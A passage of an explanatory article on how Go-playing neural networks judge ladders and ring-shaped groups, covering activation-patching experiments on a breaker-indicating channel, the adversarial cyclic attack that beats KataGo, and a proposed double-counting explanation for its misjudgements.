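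Blocks before layer 10 had almost no direct effect on the ladder move. Most of the middle layers contributed a little, apart from layers 17 and 24, and the contributions grew toward the end of the network. Some late layers instead lowered the probability of the ladder move when there was no breaker. Du suggests that these layers may prevent the network from giving extreme probabilities, but did not test this.

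The computation also involves many channels. When Du patched each of the 256 channels at every layer, 152 of them, more than half, had an effect above 1%. Another 91 had an effect between 0.1% and 1%, and 13 had an effect below 0.1%. Du concluded from these smaller effects that a large part of the network plays no role in judging these ladders.

Du decided not to map the whole computation. If each channel in each layer counts as one part, the network has 40 × 256 = 10,240 parts. The largest such map Du knew of covered a behaviour of the language model GPT-2 and divided that model into 156 parts.

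### Channel 118

The total effects showed a much simpler pattern, in which roughly the first five layers had a very large influence on the ladder move through their effect on later layers. Du therefore searched these early layers for channels that carried the information about the breaker, and found that one channel carried most of it.

The table converts Du's effects into probabilities by applying the same calculation to the averages over the 50 pairs.

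| Activations from the board with a breaker | Effect | Probability of the ladder move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.7% |
| Channel 244, layers 0 to 4 | 15.7% | 27.0% |
| Channel 118, through 154 traced parts of earlier layers | 31.5% | 18.3% |
| Channel 118, layers 0 to 4 | 79.9% | 5.6% |
| All | 100% | 3.4% |

Patching channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 replaces 5 × 361 = 1,805 numbers, about 0.4% of the activations in those layers. The other channels still come from a board without a breaker, yet the probability of the ladder move falls almost as far as it does with a breaker on the board. Channel 244 has the second-largest effect, a fifth as large as that of channel 118.

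Channel 118 influences the move only indirectly, since the early layers have almost no direct effect on the output. Later layers have to use the channel's information to lower the ladder move's score. They do this through many channels, so the computation starts narrow and then spreads out.

The information also appears about as early as the network's design allows. On one of Du's example boards, the breaker is far enough away that its effect needs at least four layers to reach the point of the ladder move. By layer 4, channel 118 differs sharply between the boards with and without a breaker. This supports the idea that the network scans the board for a breaker, because five blocks leave little room to play out a long sequence of moves internally.

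A filter could scan this way by copying a channel one point toward the upper right, much as a filter can shift a channel down by one row. Repeated copying moves a signal from a breaker in the lower left along the diagonal to the start of the ladder, two points per block. Du has not shown that channel 118 works like this, but the example explains why a network might need separate channels for ladders in different directions, because a filter that copies toward the upper right can't carry a signal toward the lower right.

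Information can travel at most 11 points in the first five layers (0 to 4). In xela's broken ladder, the nearest stone in the far corner is 12 points from White's first move, so the activations at that move cannot depend on that stone until layer 5. Patching channel 118 might still have a large effect on such a board, because patching replaces the channel across the whole board, including near the breaker, and later layers could carry the information the rest of the way. Du reports only the average effect, without a breakdown by distance.

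### What the channel responds to

Du describes channel 118 as the place where the network more or less records its judgement of the ladder. Another of Du's tests suggests, more narrowly, that the channel indicates that a white stone is positioned to break a ladder, whether or not there is a ladder to break. When Du moved one of the black stones so that the board no longer had a ladder, the move probabilities changed completely, but channel 118 looked almost the same. Du therefore calls it a breaker indicator rather than a ladder detector.

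The network must therefore recognise the ladder itself somewhere else, and combine the two pieces of information in later layers. Du's experiment could not show where the ladder is recognised. Both boards in a pair contain the same ladder, so patching one into the other leaves the information about the ladder almost unchanged. Locating that information would require pairs in which the breaker stays in place and only one board contains the ladder.

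It is also unclear how precisely the channel identifies a breaker. An attacker's stone on the ladder's path can make the breaker useless if it lies closer to the ladder. Adding such a stone should reduce channel 118's response if the channel compares the distances of the nearest stones, as moha suggested a network might, but not if it only detects a white stone in roughly the right direction. Another test would be to move the breaker one point at a time, as Uberdude proposed. If the channel identifies breakers precisely, its response should change at the point where the stone stops breaking the ladder.

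Du tried to trace how channel 118 forms by following the most important paths backwards from it. This identified 154 layer-channel pairs (41 in layer 0, 58 in layer 1, 37 in layer 2 and 18 in layer 3), involving 89 different channels. Patching only the paths through these pairs had an effect of 31.5%, about 40% of the effect of patching channel 118 itself. The rest comes through paths the search missed. The information is easy to read from channel 118, but the network computes it in a complicated way that Du could only partly reconstruct.

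The patching results are also limited because Du closely studied only ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. The network does about equally well in the other three directions but uses separate mechanisms. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver H., who worked on the project with Du, found a similar breaker indicator for each of those directions, also early in the network and with a large effect. Du gives no figures for these channels. Xela's ladder runs in the opposite direction from Du's, so channel 118 is probably not the channel that matters there.

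Du's boards also include only two starting lengths, because the network was much worse at judging shorter and longer ladders. It did worse on longer ladders even though fewer moves remain, because players rarely play ladders out in real games and the network saw few long ones in training. This suggests that it has learned something more limited than a general rule for ladders, which is partly what Tian and colleagues suspected of ELF. A network can still have a reliable way to detect a breaker but apply it only when the start of the ladder looks familiar.

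Du patched activations from boards with a breaker into boards without one and showed that channel 118 can lower the probability of the ladder move almost by itself. The reverse experiment, removing the breaker's trace from channel 118 on a board with a breaker, would show whether the network needs the channel. It would have little effect if the other channels carried enough information about the breaker. Du's experiment also covers only the policy head's probability for the attacker's next move. The value head might judge the same ladder differently, and so might the policy head when the defender is to move.

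Finally, Du left out the search, which can reject a bad ladder that the network favours. A change in the network's probabilities therefore doesn't always change the engine's move. In xela's test, the search rejected the bad ladder for the smallest networks but not for the middle-sized ones. A researcher could measure the patch's effect on the engine's moves by running the search with channel 118 patched in every position it evaluates, and recording how often the engine chooses the ladder.

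### Extending the experiment to KataGo

No one appears to have published a replication of Du's ladder experiment or a version of it for KataGo. Patching KataGo on boards like Du's would probably trace its ladder judgments back to its input planes for ladders. A closer comparison would use a network that learned without those planes, like the one Wu trained to measure how much the hand-made features helped.

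A transformer block in KataGo's newer networks can connect the start of a ladder to a distant breaker in one step. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* gives a hint of this by plotting, for one ladder position, how strongly a transformer block connected the first escaping move to every other point. The strongest connections included the fleeing stones and the distant stone they could reach. The researchers selected this map from one part of one block and did not patch it, so it shows where to look for a breaker indicator in a transformer but not whether the network uses one.

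## How cyclic attacks win, and what the engine predicts meanwhile

KataGo's ladder inputs protect it from the ladder mistakes that other engines make, but none of its inputs marks a ring. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beats KataGo by leading it to build a ring and then capturing it, though the same program loses to novices. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports these games, which reveal an evaluation error that even very large searches often fail to correct.

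### Training an opponent for KataGo

The researchers attacked a 40-block KataGo network, the strongest with a reliable rating at the time, and kept its weights fixed throughout. Their adversary program could run this network on any position and use its outputs, but could not access the weights. During a game, it could only place stones or pass.

The adversary has a small network of 6 blocks and 96 channels. It started with random weights and trained much as KataGo did, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself. AlphaGo Zero's search uses one network to suggest moves for both players, but the adversary's search uses its own network only for its own moves. For KataGo's moves, it picks a move at random according to the probabilities in KataGo's policy head. If the policy head gives a blunder a probability of 90%, about nine in ten of the visits that reach the position follow the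 blunder, whereas an ordinary search would soon turn to better replies. The adversary can therefore plan to exploit mistakes that a good player would never make.

This model of KataGo is accurate when KataGo plays without search, but less so when it searches. Simulating KataGo's whole search at each of its turns would be more accurate but would require far too much computation for training.

A randomly initialized adversary would lose every game against a strong engine, so training started against an early 6-block version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won more than half of its games, the researchers replaced its opponent with a later version. Once the adversary could beat the final network without search, they let KataGo search and gradually increased its search to 131,072 visits per move. Training took about a million games, compared with about 57 million for KataGo, but it used 14%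 as much computation because each game against an opponent with a large search requires so much of it.

### Passing too early

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained exploited the way computer rules score a finished game, rather than attacking groups. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no stones of the other colour. The adversary took one corner and left a few stray stones in KataGo's much larger area. Human players would agree these stones were dead and remove them. But when KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. The large empty area bordered stones of both colours, so it counted for neither player, and the adversary won with its corner.

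This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. In another sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move before passing, its value head always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The researchers suspect that the forecast was so wrong because self-play had produced very few positions like these. That is plausible, since players in KataGo's self-play games must capture most dead stones before the end.

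A search of 32 visits per move was enough to stop this attack, because the search only has to try a pass by each side to find that KataGo loses. The researchers also forbade KataGo from passing until its only legal moves were inside its own pass-alive territory, and the adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. KataGo's losses to this attack came from misjudging when to stop playing, so they aren't evidence that it misjudges whether a group can survive.

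The ban on passing can force KataGo to make a losing move in a seki, where the right choice is to leave the position alone. But the ban also kept new adversaries from learning the passing trick, as *Adversarial policies in Go* explains. When the researchers repeated the training against KataGo with this ban, the new adversary learned the cyclic attack.

### Win rates against KataGo

The cyclic adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these games.

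| KataGo's visits per move | Ban on passing | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The attack also works without the ban on passing, so the ban doesn't cause KataGo's vulnerability. The last row covers only 50 games, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%. The difference between 1 million and 10 million visits could be due to chance, but the decline from 97.3% is too large to be chance.

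Wang and colleagues estimate that this network plays like a weak professional without search and, with more than 128 visits, better than any human. At 512 visits, they estimate its Elo rating at over 600 points above the best human player's. These estimates are rough because they are extrapolated from ELF OpenGo's games against professionals through a series of matches between programs. But 10 million visits is so many more that KataGo must be much stronger than any human at that setting, at least in ordinary games. A single move at 10 million visits takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

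The adversary itself is weak. Wang, a novice, won both games against it, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*. On the public Go server KGS, it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In these games its search predicted KataGo's replies instead of a human's, but the researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much. A program that played better Go than KataGo would not lose to beginners, so the adversary must be exploiting a weakness specific to its opponent.

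These results all come from a 2022 network. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a KataGo network from May 2023, which had trained on ring positions for several months, beat the same adversary in 94.1% of games even without search.

### One game, move by move

A cyclic attack needs three layers of stones. The adversary has a small group on the inside, KataGo builds a ring around it, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. The diagram shows a ring just before its capture, though it is much smaller than those in the actual games.

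```
O O O O O O
O X X X X O
O X O O X O
O X O . X O
O X X X X O
O O O O O O
```

The 12 black stones have one liberty left, the empty point inside. White plays there and captures them all.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur (6 dan), analysed a typical game for *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo played Black, with 1,600 visits per move and the ban on passing. White was an earlier version of the adversary than the one in the table.

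| Move | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | White had already played several poor moves, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90%. |
| 20 | White started to form a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead. |
| 74 | White began using the dead stones to help surround Black. Over the next 100 moves or so, Black's stones in the upper left formed a ring, and White gradually closed in on it. |
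| 189 | Black had a last chance to save the ring but played elsewhere. |
| 298 | The game ended. White had captured the ring and won by 83.5 points. |

For most of the game, White's other stones stayed mainly on the second and third lines from the edge, which gave Black the centre. Pelrine suspects this helped the attack. KataGo was already strong in the centre, so it often played elsewhere when White added a stone there.

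Up to move 189, Black had several simple ways to save the ring and win by a large margin. Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found one. Saving the ring was the only thing that mattered, with no other large gain that could have justified giving it up, so KataGo's move at 189 is strong evidence that it misjudged the danger.

### KataGo's win estimates

KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of a game that it loses to the adversary. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured the error in these estimates over many games using cross-entropy loss, which is about 4.6 when KataGo gives itself a 99% chance and loses. In games that the adversary won, the average cross-entropy loss stayed high until about 40 to 50 moves before the end, when it fell close to its level in KataGo's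 games against itself.

In some games the engine's estimate first swings back and forth. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports the estimates for a game in which KataGo, playing White with 4,096 visits, lost its cyclic group at move 273.

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | Below 1% |
| 254 | Above 99% |
| 266 | Below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | Below 1% |

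These moves took place during a ko fight. The adversary's own estimates changed more slowly and were less confident. The swings may have occurred because moves in the ko fight kept pushing the capture beyond the reach of KataGo's search and then bringing it back, but the researchers don't test this. They attribute the estimates to the value network but label the averaged results with KataGo's 4,096 visits, so it's unclear how much the search contributed.

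A high estimate early in a lost game may be correct for the position at that point. In the game that Pelrine analysed, Black was winning with best play until move 189, so an estimate of 99% just before that move would have been correct for the position, even though Black went on to lose. It would become wrong only once the ring could no longer escape.

The researchers sampled 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo running a smaller search. After KataGo's last chance to win, capturing the ring took 6.4 moves on average, counting the fastest capture plus any delaying moves KataGo played. If KataGo's estimate of its winning chances falls only a move or two before the capture, the estimate stays high for several moves after the game is lost.

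As with ownership, training on self-play may do little to correct this error. Another copy of KataGo might never surround the ring, so an estimate of 99% could be fairly accurate for a game between the two copies. Rings are also very rare in normal play.

### What search can and can't correct

Search corrects the network only when it reaches positions that the network evaluates more accurately. If it stops before the capture, the network rates the ring as safe, and the search adds another high estimate to its average. The number of moves KataGo has to look ahead therefore matters a lot. If each side has five plausible moves on every turn, there are 125 possible sequences of three moves, but about 390,000 of eight. KataGo's search tries only some of them, and it can neglect the saving move or the capturing moves, just as Leela Zero's search neglected the escape from a broken ladder.

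For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Pelrine chose positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win but played the wrong move when given 1,600 visits. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits and recorded whether its top choice was a winning move. They first tested ten positions with clearly right and wrong moves, then six more in which the capture was only three moves away.

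| Visits | Correct in the first ten positions | Correct in the six three-move traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

In the last of the three-move traps, KataGo still chose a losing move after 1 million visits and found the right one after 2.5 million. More search clearly helps it evaluate these positions. But a strong engine should not need 50,000 visits to detect a three-move threat against a huge group, and in most of these positions KataGo needed more than that.

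These games came from an adversary that trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final version trained against much larger searches and sets deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 in the games with less search (p = 0.014). None of these traps was shorter than five moves. Part of the difference could be a selection effect, since with a large search KataGo probably escapes the shorter traps and wins those games. The researchers think this effect is small because the adversary still wins most of its games at this setting.

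They also took five positions from games in which KataGo lost with 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion visits for a single move. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. They estimate that 1 billion visits is about 100 times the search that programs typically use in tournaments against each other. An unlimited search would eventually find the right move, since it would play out every possible continuation, but no practical search comes close.

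The adversary's win rate also falls when KataGo searches more because the adversary predicts KataGo's moves less accurately. It predicts them as if KataGo played without search, so it sometimes delays a capture because it predicts that KataGo won't defend. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with 1 million visits. Pelrine found that in five of those nine, the adversary had trapped a ring and was winning, but then made a mistake. KataGo therefore reached a losing position in at least 46 of the 50 games, although it lost only 41.

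When the adversary simulated some of KataGo's search in those five positions, it found a correct move in each. It needed 10 simulated visits in two of them and 100,000 in the hardest. So the decline in the adversary's win rate from 97% to 72% overstates how much search improves KataGo's judgement of rings. Tests on fixed positions are better evidence because they don't depend on how the adversary plays.

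### The same error in other engines

Wang and colleagues also had the adversary play Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF up to 80,000 (*Adversarial policies in Go*). Even the best human players would almost never win at these settings, so a few wins by a beginner-level program indicate a real weakness.

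The adversary's low win rates against these engines don't show that they judge rings better than KataGo does. For the attack to succeed, the opponent has to build a ring in a suitable place, ignore the stones closing in on it, and not happen to play a move that defends it. The adversary learned to make KataGo do this, and its search still predicted KataGo's moves when it played the other engines. An engine that plays differently from KataGo can therefore spoil the attack without detecting any danger.

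David Wu tested the misjudgement more directly. He ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent reproduction of AlphaZero's method, on particular positions and looked at their move probabilities and win estimates. All three badly misjudged cyclic groups, as KataGo does. He did these checks informally and by hand, but he did not have to get each engine to build a ring first.

Wu also watched the adversary's games and thinks it memorised sequences that work against KataGo. Even in a winning position, the adversary often makes moves that would let the ring escape, because KataGo rarely exploits them. Another engine may happen to play the saving move and win. Human attackers usually close off such escapes once they are winning, so Wu expects their version of the attack to work better against other engines.

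Pelrine's games support this. He learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and used no computer help while playing. According to *Human games*, he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits per move, and beat both Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, which was based on KataGo. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

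Pelrine won after giving the KGS program nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat any opponent. In one of his games against the program without a handicap, the program's ring still had several liberties when it could no longer escape. The program played on for nearly 40 moves until Pelrine captured the ring, and then the program resigned.

Other players have since beaten several engines in the same way, so the attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves, one engine's weights or a pattern that only a computer could find. The engines learned separately but share a similar training method, and *Adversarial policies in Go* points out that they all use convolutional networks. These games alone can't show whether the training method or the type of network is responsible.

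An attack can also fail against a weaker network, even one that judges the position no better than a stronger network does. Partway through training, the adversary began to win less often against the early 6-block version of KataGo, although it was improving against later versions. Pelrine attributes this to the many unnecessary defensive moves the early network plays when it is ahead, some of which happen to save the group. Human beginners also play such moves when they can't tell whether a group needs defending.

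### From lost games to the network

In these games, KataGo overestimates a large group's chance of survival, and neither its policy head nor a normal search reliably finds the move that would save the group. Strange play alone isn't enough to cause these failures. With the ban on passing, KataGo won nearly all its games, even without search, against simple programs that played random moves, played along the edge or copied its moves in mirror image.

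It is less certain that the ring shape is what KataGo misjudges. Before the adversary learned the cyclic attack, it captured other large groups to win when KataGo played without search. It surrounded them with ko fights and single stones in atari until KataGo filled one of its own last two liberties. Most of these groups weren't rings, so KataGo's network misjudges some other large groups too, although this earlier attack almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The adversary started winning consistently against larger searches only after it had moved on to rings and then to deeper traps.

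KataGo's wins are also hard to interpret. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in all of them KataGo had built a ring or was one stone short of completing one. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but let it escape. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. KataGo may have made those moves because it detected the danger, but most were also ordinary moves for finishing a game with a large lead.

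KataGo's moves and estimates alone wouldn't show which computation goes wrong, because different errors could produce the same confident estimate and the same failure to defend. The network might miscount the group's liberties, treat the space inside the ring as eyes, or count the liberties correctly but give too much weight to the group's size. Wu suspects that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly as information travels around the ring. To test an explanation like this, researchers need pairs of positions that differ only in whether the ring is open or closed, while the liberties, the best move and the fate of every group stay the same.

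## The double-counting explanation of cyclic groups

In 2023 Wu, posting as polytope, gave the fullest version of his explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the cyclic attack. He thinks Go networks learn a way of counting that works for groups that branch like a tree but fails for groups that close into a ring. The network could be miscounting liberties, eyes or both. If he is right, cutting the ring should remove the error, and researchers should be able to find an inflated count in the network's channels.

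### Counting from stone to stone

Wu compares a convolutional network to a game of telephone because the network has to pass partial counts along the stones of a long group one step at a time.

His example is a stone in a horizontal line, with one liberty directly above it and an enemy stone below. Suppose the stones to the east have contributed three liberties so far and those to the west one. The network adds the stone's own liberty to each count, then passes 4 west and 2 east. At this stone, the group's total so far is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

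The method also works for a group with branches, because only one route connects any two stones, so each liberty reaches each stone once. A ring has two routes between any two stones, and a count can travel around it and return to the stone where it started. Unless the network keeps track of which liberties a count already includes, it adds them again each time the count goes around.

The author of the essay was surprised that KataGo had not learned liberties properly, since they are one of the most basic concepts in Go. Wu replied that two simple rules fit the training data almost equally well. One is the actual definition, which can be called the set count:

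set count = number of different empty points next to the group

The other can be called the walking count. It starts at any stone s and follows the group in every direction without turning back:

walking count(s) = e(s) + walking counts of the neighbouring stones, except the one the walk came from

Here e(s) is the number of empty points next to s. The walk ends at the tips of a branching group but continues forever on a ring.

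Even on a branching group, the walking count needs a correction. Three stones in an L shape have seven liberties, but adding up each stone's empty neighbours gives eight, because the point inside the bend touches two stones. Wu therefore includes a penalty for empty points that the same group borders from several sides. In an L shape, the network can detect this double-counting within a 3 by 3 square. Detection is harder when the two stones next to the point connect only by a long route, because the network must first determine that they belong to the same group.

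Programmers make a similar mistake when they write code to explore a network of connected points. The correct version stores every point it has visited and never returns to one. Code that doesn't store them is shorter and uses less memory, but it works only on trees and goes wrong on loops. Wu thinks a neural network is more likely to learn the walking count for the same reason. The set count is more elegant mathematically, but it requires the network to store more information during the computation.

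### A toy model of the error

The following toy model illustrates how large the error could become, though no one has shown that KataGo counts this way. In the left position, Black has a ring of 20 stones along the edge of a 6 by 6 square. In the right position, a white stone replaces the ring's upper left corner stone, leaving an open chain of 19 black stones. In this model, White's outer stones are safe.

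```
O O O . O O O O      O O O . O O O O
O X X X X X X O      O O X X X X X O
O X O O O O X O      O X O O O O X O
O X O . O O X .      O X O . O O X .
O X O O . O X O      O X O O . O X O
O X O O O O X O      O X O O O O X O
O X X X X X X O      O X X X X X X O
O O O O . O O O      O O O O . O O O
```

In both positions, the black group has three liberties, all on the outside, and each touches only one black stone. White's inner group has two eyes, so Black can't capture it. The black group has no eyes and is dead in both positions. White's inner group remains surrounded after the cut because it touches the new white stone only diagonally.

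Number the black stones clockwise, and let a(i) be the number of liberties next to stone i. In each layer, the network adds a stone's own liberties to the count that arrives from the previous stone:

m(i, t) = a(i) + m(i − 1, t − 1)

where t is the number of layers so far and all counts start at 0. In the ring, the stone before stone 1 is stone 20. In the chain, no stone comes before stone 1, so nothing arrives there.

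| Layers | Ring: count at every stone | Chain: count at the last stone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 3 |
| 40 | 6 | 3 |
| 60 | 9 | 3 |
| 80 | 12 | 3 |

Forty residual blocks contain 80 convolutions, enough for four laps of this ring. The error is larger if the network also counts anticlockwise and adds the two results, subtracting each stone's own liberties so they are included only once. This gives every stone in the chain a count of 3 and every stone in the ring a count of 23 or 24. The combined count can be wrong after as few as 11 layers, when the clockwise and anticlockwise counts first overlap on the far side of the ring.

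The model assumes that every layer applies the same rule, but each layer of a real network has its own weights, so training could make the network stop counting earlier. In the model, 20 layers of clockwise counting would give the right answer for this ring. But a chain of 40 stones needs up to 40 layers, and a network that counts for enough layers to handle long chains counts some liberties of shorter rings more than once.

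### Why training might not correct it

Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games naturally produce a large ring that isn't already safe for another reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years and usually makes the Go news. The walking count would therefore work in more than 99.9% of games, so the network would gain little from learning a more complicated rule.

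Misjudging cyclic groups adds little to KataGo's training loss if they are rare. If KataGo gave the eventual loser a 99% chance of winning in every position of one game in a thousand, its average cross-entropy loss for predicting the winner would rise by only about 0.005. The actual increase is probably smaller, because the cyclic group exists for only part of the game.

Some rings are alive, so the network can be right about them for the wrong reason. Wu, posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, gives the example of the two-headed dragon, a ring-shaped group with two eyes that would be false in an ordinary group. In a false eye, some of the surrounding stones connect to the rest only through the eye itself, so the opponent can put them in atari and force the owner to fill the eye. In a two-headed dragon, these stones also connect the long way around the ring, so both eyes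 are real and the group is alive.

Several years before the cyclic attack, Wu found that networks such as ELF's and Leela Zero's often misjudged two-headed dragons. But he doesn't say whether they judged living dragons to be dead or dead rings to be alive, and double-counting could explain only the second mistake.

The explanation also has to account for small loops, which are common in Go. Even a solid square of four stones is a loop. In 80 layers, a count could go ten times around the eight stones that enclose a one-point eye, so a network that used the plain walking count would constantly misjudge ordinary positions. Wu argues that the network can handle small loops because a few layers are enough to recognise the whole shape. Such loops also appear extremely often in the training data, and the network has to recognise them anyway to count eyes.

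The walking count therefore needs an exception for small loops that does not extend to large ones. Wu does not predict the loop size at which this exception should fail. Researchers could look for that size by testing the network on increasingly large rings, keeping the number of liberties and the life-and-death status constant.

In 2023, Wu was more than 70% confident that convolutions and the rarity of rings are the main cause, even if the details of his counting explanation are wrong. He acknowledged that he had no direct evidence that networks learn the walking count. The role of convolutions is also open to question, since *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that an engine with a vision transformer is vulnerable to the cyclic attack.

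### What happens when the ring is cut

The best evidence for Wu's explanation comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudges. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* doubts that the ring fully explains the errors, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems where a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because KataGo handles inside liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one.

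He also reported that across many positions from the attack, cutting the ring removes the error, even if the edit preserves the other tactically important features. He illustrated this with three cases. In case A, a group surrounds another and links back to itself, and KataGo misjudges it. In cases B and C, the surrounding group does not link back to itself, and KataGo judges it correctly. The result seems to be the same whether most of the surrounding group's liberties are on the outside or shared with the inner group.

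These edits make some other explanations less likely. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one player suggested that KataGo automatically treats the stones inside its group as dead, even though they have more liberties than the group around them. If this were the main problem, KataGo should still make the mistake in cases B and C, where the inner group is just as surrounded. The edits are also evidence against the idea that KataGo simply overrates large groups, since cutting a ring barely changes its size.

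Wu tested the positions by hand and did not publish how many he edited or how much KataGo's estimates changed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes similar edits in more detail. In a hand-built position, swapping the colours of two adjacent stones opens the ring without changing the score, the best moves, the liberty counts or the status of any group. In a position from a real game against KataGo, changing the colour of one stone does the same, except that the score changes by at most one point. In both positions, the ring is dead before and after the edit, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the edited board very differently from the original.

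The edits show that the network responds to whether the ring is closed, but other rules could produce the same response. For example, the network might treat everything inside a closed wall of connected stones as eye space. A white stone that cuts the wall would then remove the error, even though the network never counted anything twice.

Changing the length of the ring could help tell these two rules apart. In the toy model, a ring of 40 stones with three liberties reaches a count of only 6 after 80 layers, because 80 layers allow only two laps. Double-counting therefore predicts a smaller error for longer rings, while the eye-space rule does not. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a cyclic attack with larger, oblong rings against a KataGo network that had already trained on rings. The attack may have moved to larger rings because the network had learned to handle smaller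 ones.

Rings with a stone missing are another difficult case. Pelrine found positions in which KataGo seemed to misjudge a ring one stone short of closing. If counts passed only between solidly connected stones, they would stop at the gap. But Black can often fill such a gap, and a network that plays well has to treat secure connections much like solid ones. A count could therefore cross an empty point but stop at an enemy stone. Researchers could test this by comparing three versions of the same ring, with a black stone, a white stone or no stone at the gap.

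Wu's explanation also predicts that a network should overestimate the ring's safety, whoever owns it, because it counts the same liberties or eyes several times. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one player described the mistakes as going in opposite directions. Sometimes KataGo fails to defend its own ring, and sometimes it starts a complicated fight or plays elsewhere instead of killing a large group of the adversary's. Both can come from overestimating a ring's safety.

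A reply in the thread claims more broadly that a network that has not learned a concept usually makes errors in both directions, as pure self-play engines do with ladders. Positions where KataGo underestimates the safety of a ring would be evidence for this claim and against double-counting as a complete explanation.

### Liberties or eyes

Networks have trouble counting the liberties of large groups. In the 2019 forum thread *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ*, Wu wrote that they count correctly for small groups but are less reliable on large ones, which are often shaped like sea urchins. Leela Zero's GitHub issue 877 collects positions in which the network fails to recognize that a large group is in atari, or that a move would put it in atari. To Wu, these errors suggest that the network has no general method of counting and relies on layers of rough rules that almost always work.

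This supports the idea that counting is difficult for convolutional networks, but it isn't direct evidence of double-counting. A sea urchin has many arms and need not contain a large loop, so the walking count should handle it correctly. Long arms might cause a different error if the network stops passing counts before they cross the whole group. Some of Leela Zero's mistakes may also come from a defect in its training, which, according to moha in the same thread, affected certain ataris and its handling of legal moves.

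KataGo provides a better test because Wu gave its network liberty counts of up to three as input. For the ring in the toy model, all 20 stones would have the correct count of 3 before the network computed anything. In 2019, Wu reported that such inputs seemed to entirely remove an engine's blind spots for shortages of liberties. Yet KataGo often remains confident until a move or two before it loses a ring, by which point the ring should have few enough liberties for the inputs to give the exact number.

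Having the number of liberties in the input doesn't guarantee that KataGo's network uses it well, so its main error could still be about literal liberties. The adversary's earlier attack, which worked when KataGo played without search, got it to fill one of a large group's last two liberties, even though the input marks such groups. Wang and colleagues conclude from games early in the adversary's training that older KataGo networks had considerable trouble judging liberties without search. Wu's 2019 claim may therefore hold only when search can correct the network.

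Wu expects a strong network to track the number of moves needed to capture a group, which he calls its fighting liberties, rather than its literal liberty count. This number can depend on the purpose. For example, a group might have six fighting liberties in a race against one neighbour but four against another, because two extra moves help only against the first. A ko can also make the number uncertain. KataGo's inputs don't contain fighting liberties, so the network has to compute them, and it could count them twice around a ring even if it has the literal liberty count.

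A network could also count eyes twice, and Wu expects this mistake to have clearer consequences than a mistake about liberties. If a surrounded ring has one eye and the network counts it again on a second lap around the ring, the network gets a total of two. In its training data, almost every group with two or more eyes is alive, whatever surrounds it, so the network should be almost certain that the ring is alive.

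Extra liberties have a less predictable effect. If the ring is racing against a group with ten liberties, counting 12 liberties instead of 3 makes the ring appear to win a race it is losing. But if every surrounding group has two eyes and the ring has none, the ring is dead whether it has 3 liberties or 12. Training data contain few groups with extremely high liberty counts, so networks could differ in how they respond to an inflated count.

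KataGo's confidence of more than 99% in a doomed ring therefore fits an inflated eye count better than an inflated liberty count. Wu says his own tests of networks' outputs also suggest that they misjudge eyes in this way. However, repeatedly counting around a ring can't produce eyes if the count starts at zero, so the network would first have to treat something along the ring as a real or partial eye, such as the space around the stones inside it. If KataGo also misjudges rings with no plausible eye space, the error must involve something other than eyes, such as liberties.

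A single faulty count may be too simple an explanation. Wu calls his own description of the walking count an oversimplification. According to posts in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, later networks that trained on rings learned the basic positions first, and only later those in which the ring has a larger eye. That looks more like learning many related cases than replacing one wrong rule with the right one.

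### Pooling along a group

KataGo's global pooling layers don't solve the counting problem, because their averages combine the liberties of every group. Suppose one group has three liberties and another has nine. The layer's output can give the total of 12, but not which group has three. The network could use separate channels for different groups, but a position can contain dozens of groups, and their shapes change from game to game.

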